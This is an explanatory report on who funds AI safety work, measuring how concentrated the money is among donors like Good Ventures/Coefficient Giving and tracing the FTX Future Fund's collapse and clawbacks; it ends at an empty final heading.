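# Who funds AI safety work: dependence on a few donors and the efforts to widen the base

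## Who pays for AI safety work, and how does the money reach researchers?

AI safety funding is philanthropic money for work on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as deliberate misuse of a very capable system or loss of human control over one. It pays for technical research, policy work and field-building, which means training people and setting up institutions to employ them. Most of the money has come from one married couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has been a smaller, separate source.

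Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends nearly all of the couple's grants. Its chair, Tuna, described its AI safety work in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's centre on philanthropy. Some of the money goes to finding out what the most advanced systems can do, through journalism and tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack. Some pays for safeguards, from research on detecting misbehaviour in AI systems to policy think tanks. The rest supports people who want careers in the field, in government, universities or civil society.

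Governments and companies also spend money on AI safety. The United States, Britain and several other countries have government AI safety institutes, though these have had trouble keeping staff, according to Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). AI companies employ their own safety teams, which work on problems the company chooses. Groups that want to study AI risk outside government and these companies have mostly had to seek money from philanthropy.

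A single organization can receive both philanthropic and industry-backed money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, other philanthropic funders, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

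### From Facebook shares to a research nonprofit

Four roles recur in AI safety funding. A donor is the person or foundation whose money is given away. A grantmaker investigates proposals and chooses which to fund, using its own money or someone else's. A philanthropic adviser recommends grants but leaves the final decision to the donor. A regrantor is an individual authorised to choose grants from a budget of someone else's money. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, as the path of money from Moskovitz's fortune shows.

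The money begins as Facebook stock. The couple may move it into their foundation, Good Ventures, or into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor suggests grants. They have placed about $10 billion in Good Ventures, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Either way, the money must then be used for charity, but nobody has yet picked a recipient.

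The foundation Good Ventures has no full-time staff and accepts no unsolicited requests, so researchers apply to Coefficient Giving instead. Coefficient Giving serves Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff", as it puts it in *Who We Are*. Its staff investigate each proposal and decide whether to recommend it.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the people who investigate grants work for a limited liability company and most of those who research causes work for a separate nonprofit, neither of which makes grants. The money comes from one of several other entities: the Good Ventures Foundation, a donor-advised fund, a public charity named Coefficient Giving Advisors, or the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a "social welfare" organisation, which American law allows to lobby more freely than a charity.

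The money then goes to a grantee. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, Smith reports. It is fair to say Coefficient Giving made that grant, since it chose the recipient, but it is an adviser to Good Ventures because the foundation can say no. Some money can go through another step, if a grantmaker gives part of its budget to regrantors and lets them pick the recipients.

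Good Ventures reports that in 2023 it funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, across all causes, and about $4 million of grants in other areas of its own interest. More than 99% of the money therefore followed the adviser's recommendations. This share is limited evidence of who decides, because it doesn't show whether the donors influenced the recommendations before they were written. They are in a position to do so. Tuna chairs the four-person board that governs the adviser's grant staff, and Moskovitz has another of the seats. Forbes India also reports that Tuna and Berger hold weekly walking meetings on matters such as strategy and the pace of giving.

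### How the arrangement arose

Tuna left the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 to work on the couple's giving and spent about a year interviewing experts. Many advised her to fund whatever she felt passionate about, which she did not find useful. She later complained to Stanford PACS that there was no infrastructure for donors who had a lot of money but no fixed idea of where it should go.

She found that GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had launched in 2007, came closest to her own thinking, and she joined its board in April 2011. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, wrote that the two organisations would "act as a single team", sharing a list of priorities and a process for requests, while each kept full authority over its own money. He thought the arrangement was unusual and acknowledged that it might prove a bad idea. The joint project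 began as GiveWell Labs and was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, according to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per dollar.

Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell on June 1, 2017. Karnofsky (2017) explained why in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them to donors giving any amount, while Open Philanthropy served a few very rich donors and looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable. That often meant making bets that reasonable people would dispute, and Karnofsky did not want those bets to damage GiveWell's reputation for caution. He also explained why Open Philanthropy chose to be a limited liability company instead of a private foundation. A foundation would have made contributions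 to operating costs tax-deductible but restricted the time staff could spend on anything other than charities, such as investments and lobbying groups.

From early on, the couple intended to spend their fortune rather than endow an institution that would outlast them. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth. By 2012, Karnofsky was reporting that they aimed to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes. A later post on GiveWell's blog described a plan to increase giving as Open Philanthropy's staff grew, until the rate was high enough to give away the full amount in time. More recently, the couple have spoken of giving away the vast majority as quickly as they can.

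Moskovitz and Tuna have found it difficult to spend down their fortune. Forbes India puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion in the foundation, and their donations at more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. That is under 3% of the total in a year, and a fortune earning ordinary investment returns would keep growing at that rate of giving. Tuna told Stanford PACS that they are now approaching a rate that would spend it down. If they succeed, the largest source of AI safety money will eventually run out, as they intend.

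### The first grants

AI safety was a very small field when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed it in 2015. The survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found two established organisations with known budgets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on making very capable AI safe, had raised $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran on about $1 million a year.

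Tallinn began funding AI safety before the couple did. According to the same survey, he was a major donor to MIRI and later co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He gave separately from the couple, but the people involved knew each other. GiveWell's staff had talked with him as early as 2011, and the couple's 2015 grant for AI safety went to FLI.

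That grant added to money from Elon Musk, who gave FLI $10 million for regranting to researchers after an FLI conference in January 2015. (In the terms above, FLI acted as a grantmaker rather than a regrantor, because it was an organisation with a review panel.) FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of this sum and received around 300, which together asked for about $100 million. Open Philanthropy's staff and an adviser read the applications, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,186,000 after concluding that good ones would go without funding. Part of the problem was that Musk's gift required FLI to pay the money out evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, which made it nearly impossible to spend the whole budget if any of the chosen projects lasted only one or two years. The additional money removed that difficulty, and the competition funded 37 projects.

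Larger grants soon followed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5.5 million to launch a centre under Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, also contributed, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI received $500,000 the same year, despite Open Philanthropy's strong reservations about its research, and then $3.75 million over three years, according to the funder's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*.

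The largest of these early grants was of a different kind. In Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) the adviser recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy came back with a broader proposal, because it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership: a say in how a leading laboratory handled safety, and a closer view of the research. At $10 million a year, the grant was eight times the size of MIRI's. (Moskovitz's 2021 stake in Anthropic, another AI company, was a private investment and not a grant.)

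### Why few others gave

In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky announced that the cause would become a major priority and wrote that he knew of no other private funder of similar size. He said that Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, that government funders interested in the area seemed heavily constrained, and that individual donors either gave less or cared about other aspects of the problem.

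One obstacle was that the cause looked strange. Tuna recalls that the risks "felt speculative to most people", and Berger remembers people finding the interest "really weird". Donors also had to be willing to spend money now because of a modest probability of an enormous outcome. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) at 10% or more within twenty years, but he also thought it quite plausible that it was more than a century away.

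The other obstacle, as Karnofsky saw it, was a shortage of "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that staff could investigate and recommend without much work. A donor who wanted to give $10 million to an established AI safety charity in 2015 would have found MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, each spending about $1 million a year. Giving more than they could use required someone to find researchers, persuade them that the subject was respectable and judge their proposals. Senior staff time was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy, and most donors had no such staff.

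The FLI competition only partly supports this account. Researchers were evidently willing to take the money, since they asked for sixteen times what was on offer. But applying takes little effort, and Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's early estimate had led it to expect. The field seems to have lacked organisations that could absorb large sums and people who could tell good proposals from bad ones. All of this testimony comes from people who gave and now regard the decision as far-sighted. Donors who looked at the cause and declined may have had better reasons than finding it odd. Karnofsky worried in 2016 about an "echo chamber", in which his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his view of the cause's importance.

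### Three kinds of concentration

People who call AI safety funding concentrated may mean that a few donors supply most of the money, that a few people choose most of the grants, or that a grantee gets most of its budget from one source. Each of these can change without the others.

Who owns the money matters most if a donor loses their fortune or their interest in the field. Any new donor makes ownership less concentrated, but the choice of grants need not change. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna across all its causes, according to Stanford PACS. To the extent that those donors follow its recommendations, the same staff are choosing grants for more people. Conversely, a single donor could divide a budget among twenty regrantors, who would each choose grants using money from the same source.

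An individual grantee can depend more on one adviser than on any single donor. Suppose a nonprofit with a budget of $1 million gets $400,000 from Good Ventures, $300,000 from another donor who follows Coefficient Giving's advice, and $300,000 from Tallinn. No donor supplies more than 40% of the budget, but Coefficient Giving's staff directed 70% of it, and the nonprofit would probably have to close if they lost confidence in it.

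Open Philanthropy recognised early that relying on one donor was a problem. In its 2017 write-up of the OpenAI grant, it said it was often hesitant to provide too much of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable in this case because OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, which was "less true of other grantees in this space to date". Its 2017 grant to MIRI, for example, came to $1.25 million a year, slightly more than MIRI had raised in total in 2014. That comparison does not show what share of MIRI's 2017 budget the grant covered.

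GiveWell limits support from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving to 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). A charity with thousands of other donors can follow such a rule, but a new AI safety group in 2016 could not have done so without finding the other 80% elsewhere. By 2025, FAR.AI could name five principal supporters for its $30 million and listed diversified funding among its strengths. However, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* does not give amounts by funder, so the largest of the five may have supplied anywhere from a fifth of the money to nearly all of it.

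## How much of the money comes from one source?

For the whole field, as for FAR.AI, the number of funders is a poor guide to how concentrated the money is. Trace, a public database of AI safety grants, had records of over 700 funders when it opened in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*. That total counts someone who gave $1,000 the same as Good Ventures.

The concentration index corrects for size. It starts from each funder's share of the year's money, written as a fraction. Squaring the shares and adding them up gives the index, H:

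H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is the sum of the squares of each funder's share. Squaring shrinks small shares much more than large ones, so small funders barely affect the result. The index is also the probability that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. It is 1 if there is only one funder, and 0.25 if four funders give equal amounts (4 × 0.25² = 0.25). Economists use the same measure, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge how competitive a market is.

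The effective number of funders is 1/H. For four equal funders, this is 1/0.25 = 4. If one of the four supplied 70% of the money and the others 10% each, H would be 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number would fall to 1.9.

### The funder table

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives annual amounts for thirteen funders. Manifund is an online platform for funding projects, and it appears in its own table. These are the figures in its edition of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars:

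| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of its plans |
| Astralis Foundation, a British pooled fund | not listed | 100 | Target |
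| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded chiefly by Tallinn | 35 | 64 | Main round's recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a new platform with a panel of evaluators | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
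| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | 11 | Ten months' grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, a German investor's grant programme | not listed | 10 | Pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months' grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 1.2 | 4 | Roughly what LTFF had left when it closed |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

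In 2025 Coefficient Giving's $409 million was 72% of the total. Squaring each of the eight funders' shares and adding the results gives a concentration index of 0.54, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 0.522, Longview for 0.011 and the other six together for 0.008. Dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of funders of 1.85, which means the money was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had each given half.

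If 2026 giving matches expectations, Coefficient's share would fall to 54% and the index to 0.33, equivalent to 3.0 equal funders. Coefficient would more than double its giving, but the other funders' combined giving would rise from $157 million to $852 million. Few of these other funders are new to the cause. The first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from earlier in 2026, noted that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

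### How far the estimates can be trusted

Only the 2026 figures for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund are based mainly on grants already made or recommended. Together they make up less than 5% of the column's total. The other figures are mostly forecasts, targets and guesses.

The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation matters most. The foundation announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and Manifund used that figure to estimate $250 million for the year. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants. Excluding the foundation would reduce the effective number of funders for 2026 from 3.0 to 2.4, so about half of the apparent improvement since 2025 depends on Manifund's guess.

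The first edition put Longview's figure for 2026 at about $350 million, which was double the increase in the all-time total on Longview's website during the first half of the year, from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition instead uses $200 million, the aim Longview stated in hiring materials that it has since taken down.

The 2025 figures are firmer but still inexact. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient is the sum of the grants listed for two Coefficient funds, one devoted to AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Some of the second fund's grants may not concern AI. Its total was $97 million two weeks before Manifund checked it in October, so Coefficient seems to reclassify or re-date grants after publishing them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million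 for its technical AI safety, security and field-building work in 2025. Using that figure instead of $409 million lowers Coefficient's share to 69%.

Other corrections are smaller. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI's share of SFF's grants at 86%, and excluding the non-AI grants changes Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, but it raised and gave out more than $30 million in its first eighteen months. If it gave out all of that in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 69%.

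Unpublished grants could make Coefficient's share higher than estimated. Its public database omits its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Both grants belong to 2026, for which Manifund used Coefficient's forecast instead of the database. But the 2025 figure comes from the database, and Manifund's compiler did not know how much was missing. An extra $100 million would raise Coefficient's share for that year from 72% to 76%.

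### Donors behind the grantmakers

The table lists organisations that move money, some of them for several donors. In 2025 about a fifth of the money Coefficient directed across all causes came from donors other than Good Ventures. If the same was true of its AI grants, Good Ventures supplied about $327 million, or 58% of the table's total, while Coefficient's staff chose or recommended 72% of it.

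Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, "plus more" from dozens of other funders. So the 2025 figure may include other funders' money while the $1 billion figure for 2026 leaves it out. Part of the fall in Coefficient's share between the two years could come from this change in what Manifund counted.

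Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient. He is paying for $29.0 million of SFF's main 2026 round, while Tallinn is paying for $34.1 million, and he was expected to give about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round when it was announced. Adding these amounts to Good Ventures' money raises the largest share for 2026 from 54% to 56%. Conversely, an index of grantmakers treats Astralis as a single source, even though its money comes from more than a dozen donors and none of them dominates.

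A few sums appear twice. AISTOF gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, and most of LTFF's remaining money went into the first Lightcone Commons round. Coefficient also funds BlueDot, which makes grants of its own. Each of these overlaps is less than 1% of the year's total.

The next table shows how much each correction matters.

| Case | Largest share | Concentration index | Effective number of funders |
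|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% | 0.54 | 1.85 |
| 2025, Coefficient at $351 million | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2025, Astralis added at $30 million | 69% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 2026, as listed | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2026, Longview at $350 million | 50% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 2026, Moskovitz's other gifts counted with Good Ventures | 56% | 0.35 | 2.9 |

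One grantmaker directed about 70% of the money in 2025, and estimates of that share vary little. For 2026, the estimated share from one grantmaker ranges from half to nearly two-thirds, and it will stay uncertain until the larger funders publish what they gave.

### Why published totals disagree

There are at least four figures for how much Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, and the highest is 2.6 times the lowest. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million, which covers only the technical AI safety team. The $324 million on the AI fund's page also includes other AI work. The $351 million in Coefficient's September announcement covers technical work, security and field-building, and the $409 million figure adds the catastrophic-risk fund.

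Totals also depend on whether they count money promised or money paid. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, about half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. But Coefficient also expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and had already given more than $150 million to biosecurity. These sums exceed $2 billion even without farm animal welfare and its other causes. The AI figure probably includes multi-year grants in full, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If so, Coefficient's share of the money that grantees receive in 2026 may be lower than its share of the money promised to them.

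The gap is widest for 2024. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, put philanthropic spending on climate risk at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety.

Adding up the funders gives a much lower figure. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and field-building. SFF gave $41 million across all its causes, Longview less than $30 million and LTFF about $6 million. The total is about $245 million, 69% of it from Open Philanthropy. Some of the gap must come from smaller funders, and some from work the $168 million leaves out, perhaps including AI policy. But together those would have to double the total just to reach the bottom of the implied range. The sum of the funders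 is a better guide to 2024 than the climate comparison, which was a rough argument for bringing in donors.

That sum also supports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, who had helped recommend SFF's grants that year. He wrote in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures. For Open Philanthropy's share to fall below half, funders missing from the $245 million would have had to give more than $90 million. That seems unlikely, since Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences gave about $55 million between them a year later, when the whole field was larger. (Todd was counting Good Ventures' own money, and Open Philanthropy's share includes whatever it directed for other donors.)

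Funding was also concentrated in earlier years. Stephen McAleese, who compiled grant records in 2023, cited estimates of total AI safety spending of about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. For 2022 he found about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, $7 million from SFF and $5 million from LTFF. Open Philanthropy's share of those four figures was 62%, and the effective number of funders was 2.1, about the same diversity as in 2025. But the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Without it, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 86% and the effective number 1.3.

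### How much a single grantee gets from one funder

Todd also estimated that organisations which could get money from Good Ventures often received 80% of their funding from it. Three of these organisations have published enough to check his estimate at least roughly.

FAR.AI has the highest estimated share from a single funder. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient's grant records, lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI, dated September 2025. If the "over $30 million" that FAR.AI announced for 2025 includes the full grant, Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) supplied up to 96% of that total, and the other named supporters gave the rest. The grant averages about $9.6 million a year, so its share of any one year's spending could be quite different.

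The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, was closer to Todd's figure. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of American tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to the centre for 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million, or 71%. The next largest sum, $2.5 million, came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for individual donors, so the original donors cannot be identified from the filings. The filings also leave out gifts that individuals made directly. Good Ventures' share of the centre's total income could therefore have been lower than 71%, but the share from Moskovitz and Tuna could have been higher if some of the community foundation's money was theirs.

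BlueDot Impact had raised $71 million by September 2026, according to its chief executive. A three-year grant from Coefficient made up $25.6 million of that, or 36%. Coefficient's true share must be somewhat higher, because it later gave BlueDot another grant to take over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers.

Three organisations are too few to show what happens "often", especially when their figures cover different periods and count different kinds of income. The figures make 80% plausible for some grantees, but it clearly did not apply to all of them.

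Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. If a group sets such a limit, a shortage of other donors also restricts how much it can take from Good Ventures. A group that will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, for example, has to raise at least a dollar elsewhere for every dollar it takes. Muehlhauser gave this wish to diversify as one reason why organisations that Coefficient rates highly can still be short of money, because money from other sources is scarcer.

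### Adding government and company money

The figures so far cover only philanthropy. In 2023 McAleese also estimated the cost of AI companies' own safety teams. He guessed the size of the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, then multiplied by about twice the typical salary to cover benefits, computing and offices. The result was $32 million a year, within a range of $19–54 million. Adding that to his 2022 figures for philanthropy lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 62% to 49%.

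Government research funding added much less. McAleese estimated academic money from outside effective altruism at about $1 million in a normal year. A two-year, $20 million programme at the US government's National Science Foundation provided another $10 million in 2023, but Open Philanthropy had paid $5 million of the programme's total.

Counting company safety teams could change Coefficient's 2026 share just as much. Adding about $150 million a year of outside spending would bring that share below half. At $600,000 per researcher, McAleese's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic, that is about 250 people across the industry. His 2023 guess for the four companies was between 25 and 95. Whether Coefficient pays for most AI safety work, or only for most of the philanthropic part, may therefore depend on how many company employees count as safety researchers.

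Some government and company money reaches outside groups. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as the philanthropic funders AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, so adding it to the table would count some philanthropic money twice. In the United States, the government research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each through the AI Forge programme. The company-backed AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now seems to be winding down.

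In autumn 2026, Mercor, which sells AI training data, set aside $5 million for outside safety research, and the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. Together these commitments would add about $55 million to the 2026 total, most of it computing time, which can't be used for salaries. They would lower Coefficient's share from 54% to 52%. By comparison, Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

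## What happens when a large donor disappears?

The concentration index describes funders' shares of one year's money, but grantees also need to know who will still be paying the next year. AI safety has lost a major funder outright once, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 after starting that February. The fund supplied 27% of the money McAleese found for the four main funders that year. Its collapse did more damage than an ordinary end to funding, because creditors of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange behind it, had a claim on money grantees had already received.

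### The fund's first months

The Future Fund belonged to the charitable foundation of FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promoted himself as an exceptionally generous billionaire. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) said that the fund's staff planned to give out at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Its causes included safe AI development, protection against pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism itself. The newsletter *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) suggested that even the lower figure would put the fund's giving at a similar level to Open Philanthropy's.

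By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million in total. The staff chose some grants themselves, picked others from an open call for applications, and left the rest to regrantors.

| Who proposed the grant | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
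|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Applicants to the open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| The fund's staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $4 million |

(The AI figures for staff are what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the fund's AI total.)

Staff controlled more than half of the money overall, but regrantors found most of the AI grants. Nearly half of the regrantors' AI money was a single $5 million grant to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit. Much smaller grants, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, went to more than 20 university students for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety.

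The FTX Future Fund started with 21 regrantors, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), and expanded to more than 100 in April. Each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Regrantors found projects, dealt with the recipients and sent in recommendations. Staff checked these mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually replied within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether it later supported the same projects directly.

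The staff liked regranting best. They said they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and that it took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. They estimated that they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. So the programme seems to have widened the range of projects the fund heard about more than the range it was willing to support. The staff were assessing their own programme after a few months, when most of the projects had not had time to produce results.

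A hundred regrantors could now choose grants for the fund, but all the money still came from FTX. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for them to use by October. By mid-June they had used $31 million, and more than half had made no grants.

### Unpaid promises and demands for repayment

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote in an open letter that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded them. They also warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

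People who had already received their grants could be asked to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate collects whatever it can for creditors, the people the company owes. The estate can demand the return of gifts the company made in the period before it failed, on the grounds that the money should have gone to creditors. These demands are called clawbacks. A charity can face one even if it knew nothing of any wrongdoing and has spent the grant as agreed.

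A 1998 law gives American charities some protection when an individual donor goes bankrupt. Habryka, whose organisation the FTX estate sued, argued that Congress should extend it to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this would not have helped FTX's grantees, because the law does not protect gifts made with intent to defraud creditors. The commenter also doubted that it should protect them, because a charity at least got some use out of the money, while FTX's customers got nothing from the gift.

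The FTX estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to a court-appointed examiner's findings, which Molly summarised for other charities in *FTX Examiner Report*. The lawyers concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money back.

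Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several effective altruism organisations, paid the estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation. If the examiner's total includes this payment, it accounts for more than a third of the money returned. Effective Ventures said in the discussion under *Habryka's quick takes* that it had already secured funding for its settlements and none of its projects would have to contribute. A smaller organisation could not count on finding a donor to pay its settlement.

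FTX's customers did far better than people expected in 2022. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that most would probably receive 118% of their claims. The largest gains went to hedge funds and other investors who had bought claims from customers, in some cases for a few cents on the dollar. This complicated the moral argument for returning grants, because some of the benefit would go to these investors rather than to people who had lost their savings. The prospect of full repayment may also have weakened some of the estate's legal claims, since lawyers thought it would make clawbacks that did not depend on fraud harder to argue for.

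### How three grantees fared

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems act as intended, had received $1.25 million from FTX. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) states that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that ARC would set aside the full amount to return. ARC thought the decision was particularly easy in its case because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. ARC said it might reconsider if customers and creditors unexpectedly got all their money back, which is roughly what happened.

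Lightcone Infrastructure had neither of these advantages. It runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, and a conference campus in Berkeley. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, said the organization had received around $4 million from FTX during 2022 and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. The estate's complaint included a further $1 million that FTX had paid as a deposit for Lightcone. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned this money and that the company handling the property sale still held it.

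Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023. Habryka asked both Open Philanthropy and SFF for funds to give back to the creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF's grants barely covered Lightcone's existing debts. Lightcone then offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, about $700,000 to $900,000. The estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer and filed suit. Habryka had also left some of the estate's earlier messages unanswered while he looked for a bankruptcy lawyer, as the lawyers he interviewed had advised. He later thought this advice was a mistake.

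Lightcone returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. It had already spent the FTX money on its work, so it had to find the money for both elsewhere. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, partly because of FTX, but also because other funders were changing their plans and an expensive renovation had ended.

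Some of the harm to Lightcone came from losing money it had expected but never received. FTX had not directly paid for the Berkeley campus, but it had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka did not originally plan for the campus to cover its own costs. Grantees can take on commitments because they expect more funding later, and a list of unpaid grants would not show how a donor's failure affects those commitments.

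The third case involves the Center for AI Safety, which received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, according to FTX's bankruptcy estate. In October 2023, almost a year after the bankruptcy, the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain details of the payments and any related contracts (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023). The centre therefore had to plan its work that year without knowing whether it would have to repay the money, which was more than the entire budget of many AI safety groups.

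Other grantees gave money back. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on catastrophic risks, returned all its FTX funds in a settlement. One individual who had received $33,000 still had about $6,000 unspent when the legal deadline for demanding it back passed in 2024. In Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, the grantee concluded that keeping the rest would be wrong even though nobody could now compel its return.

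### Who filled the gap?

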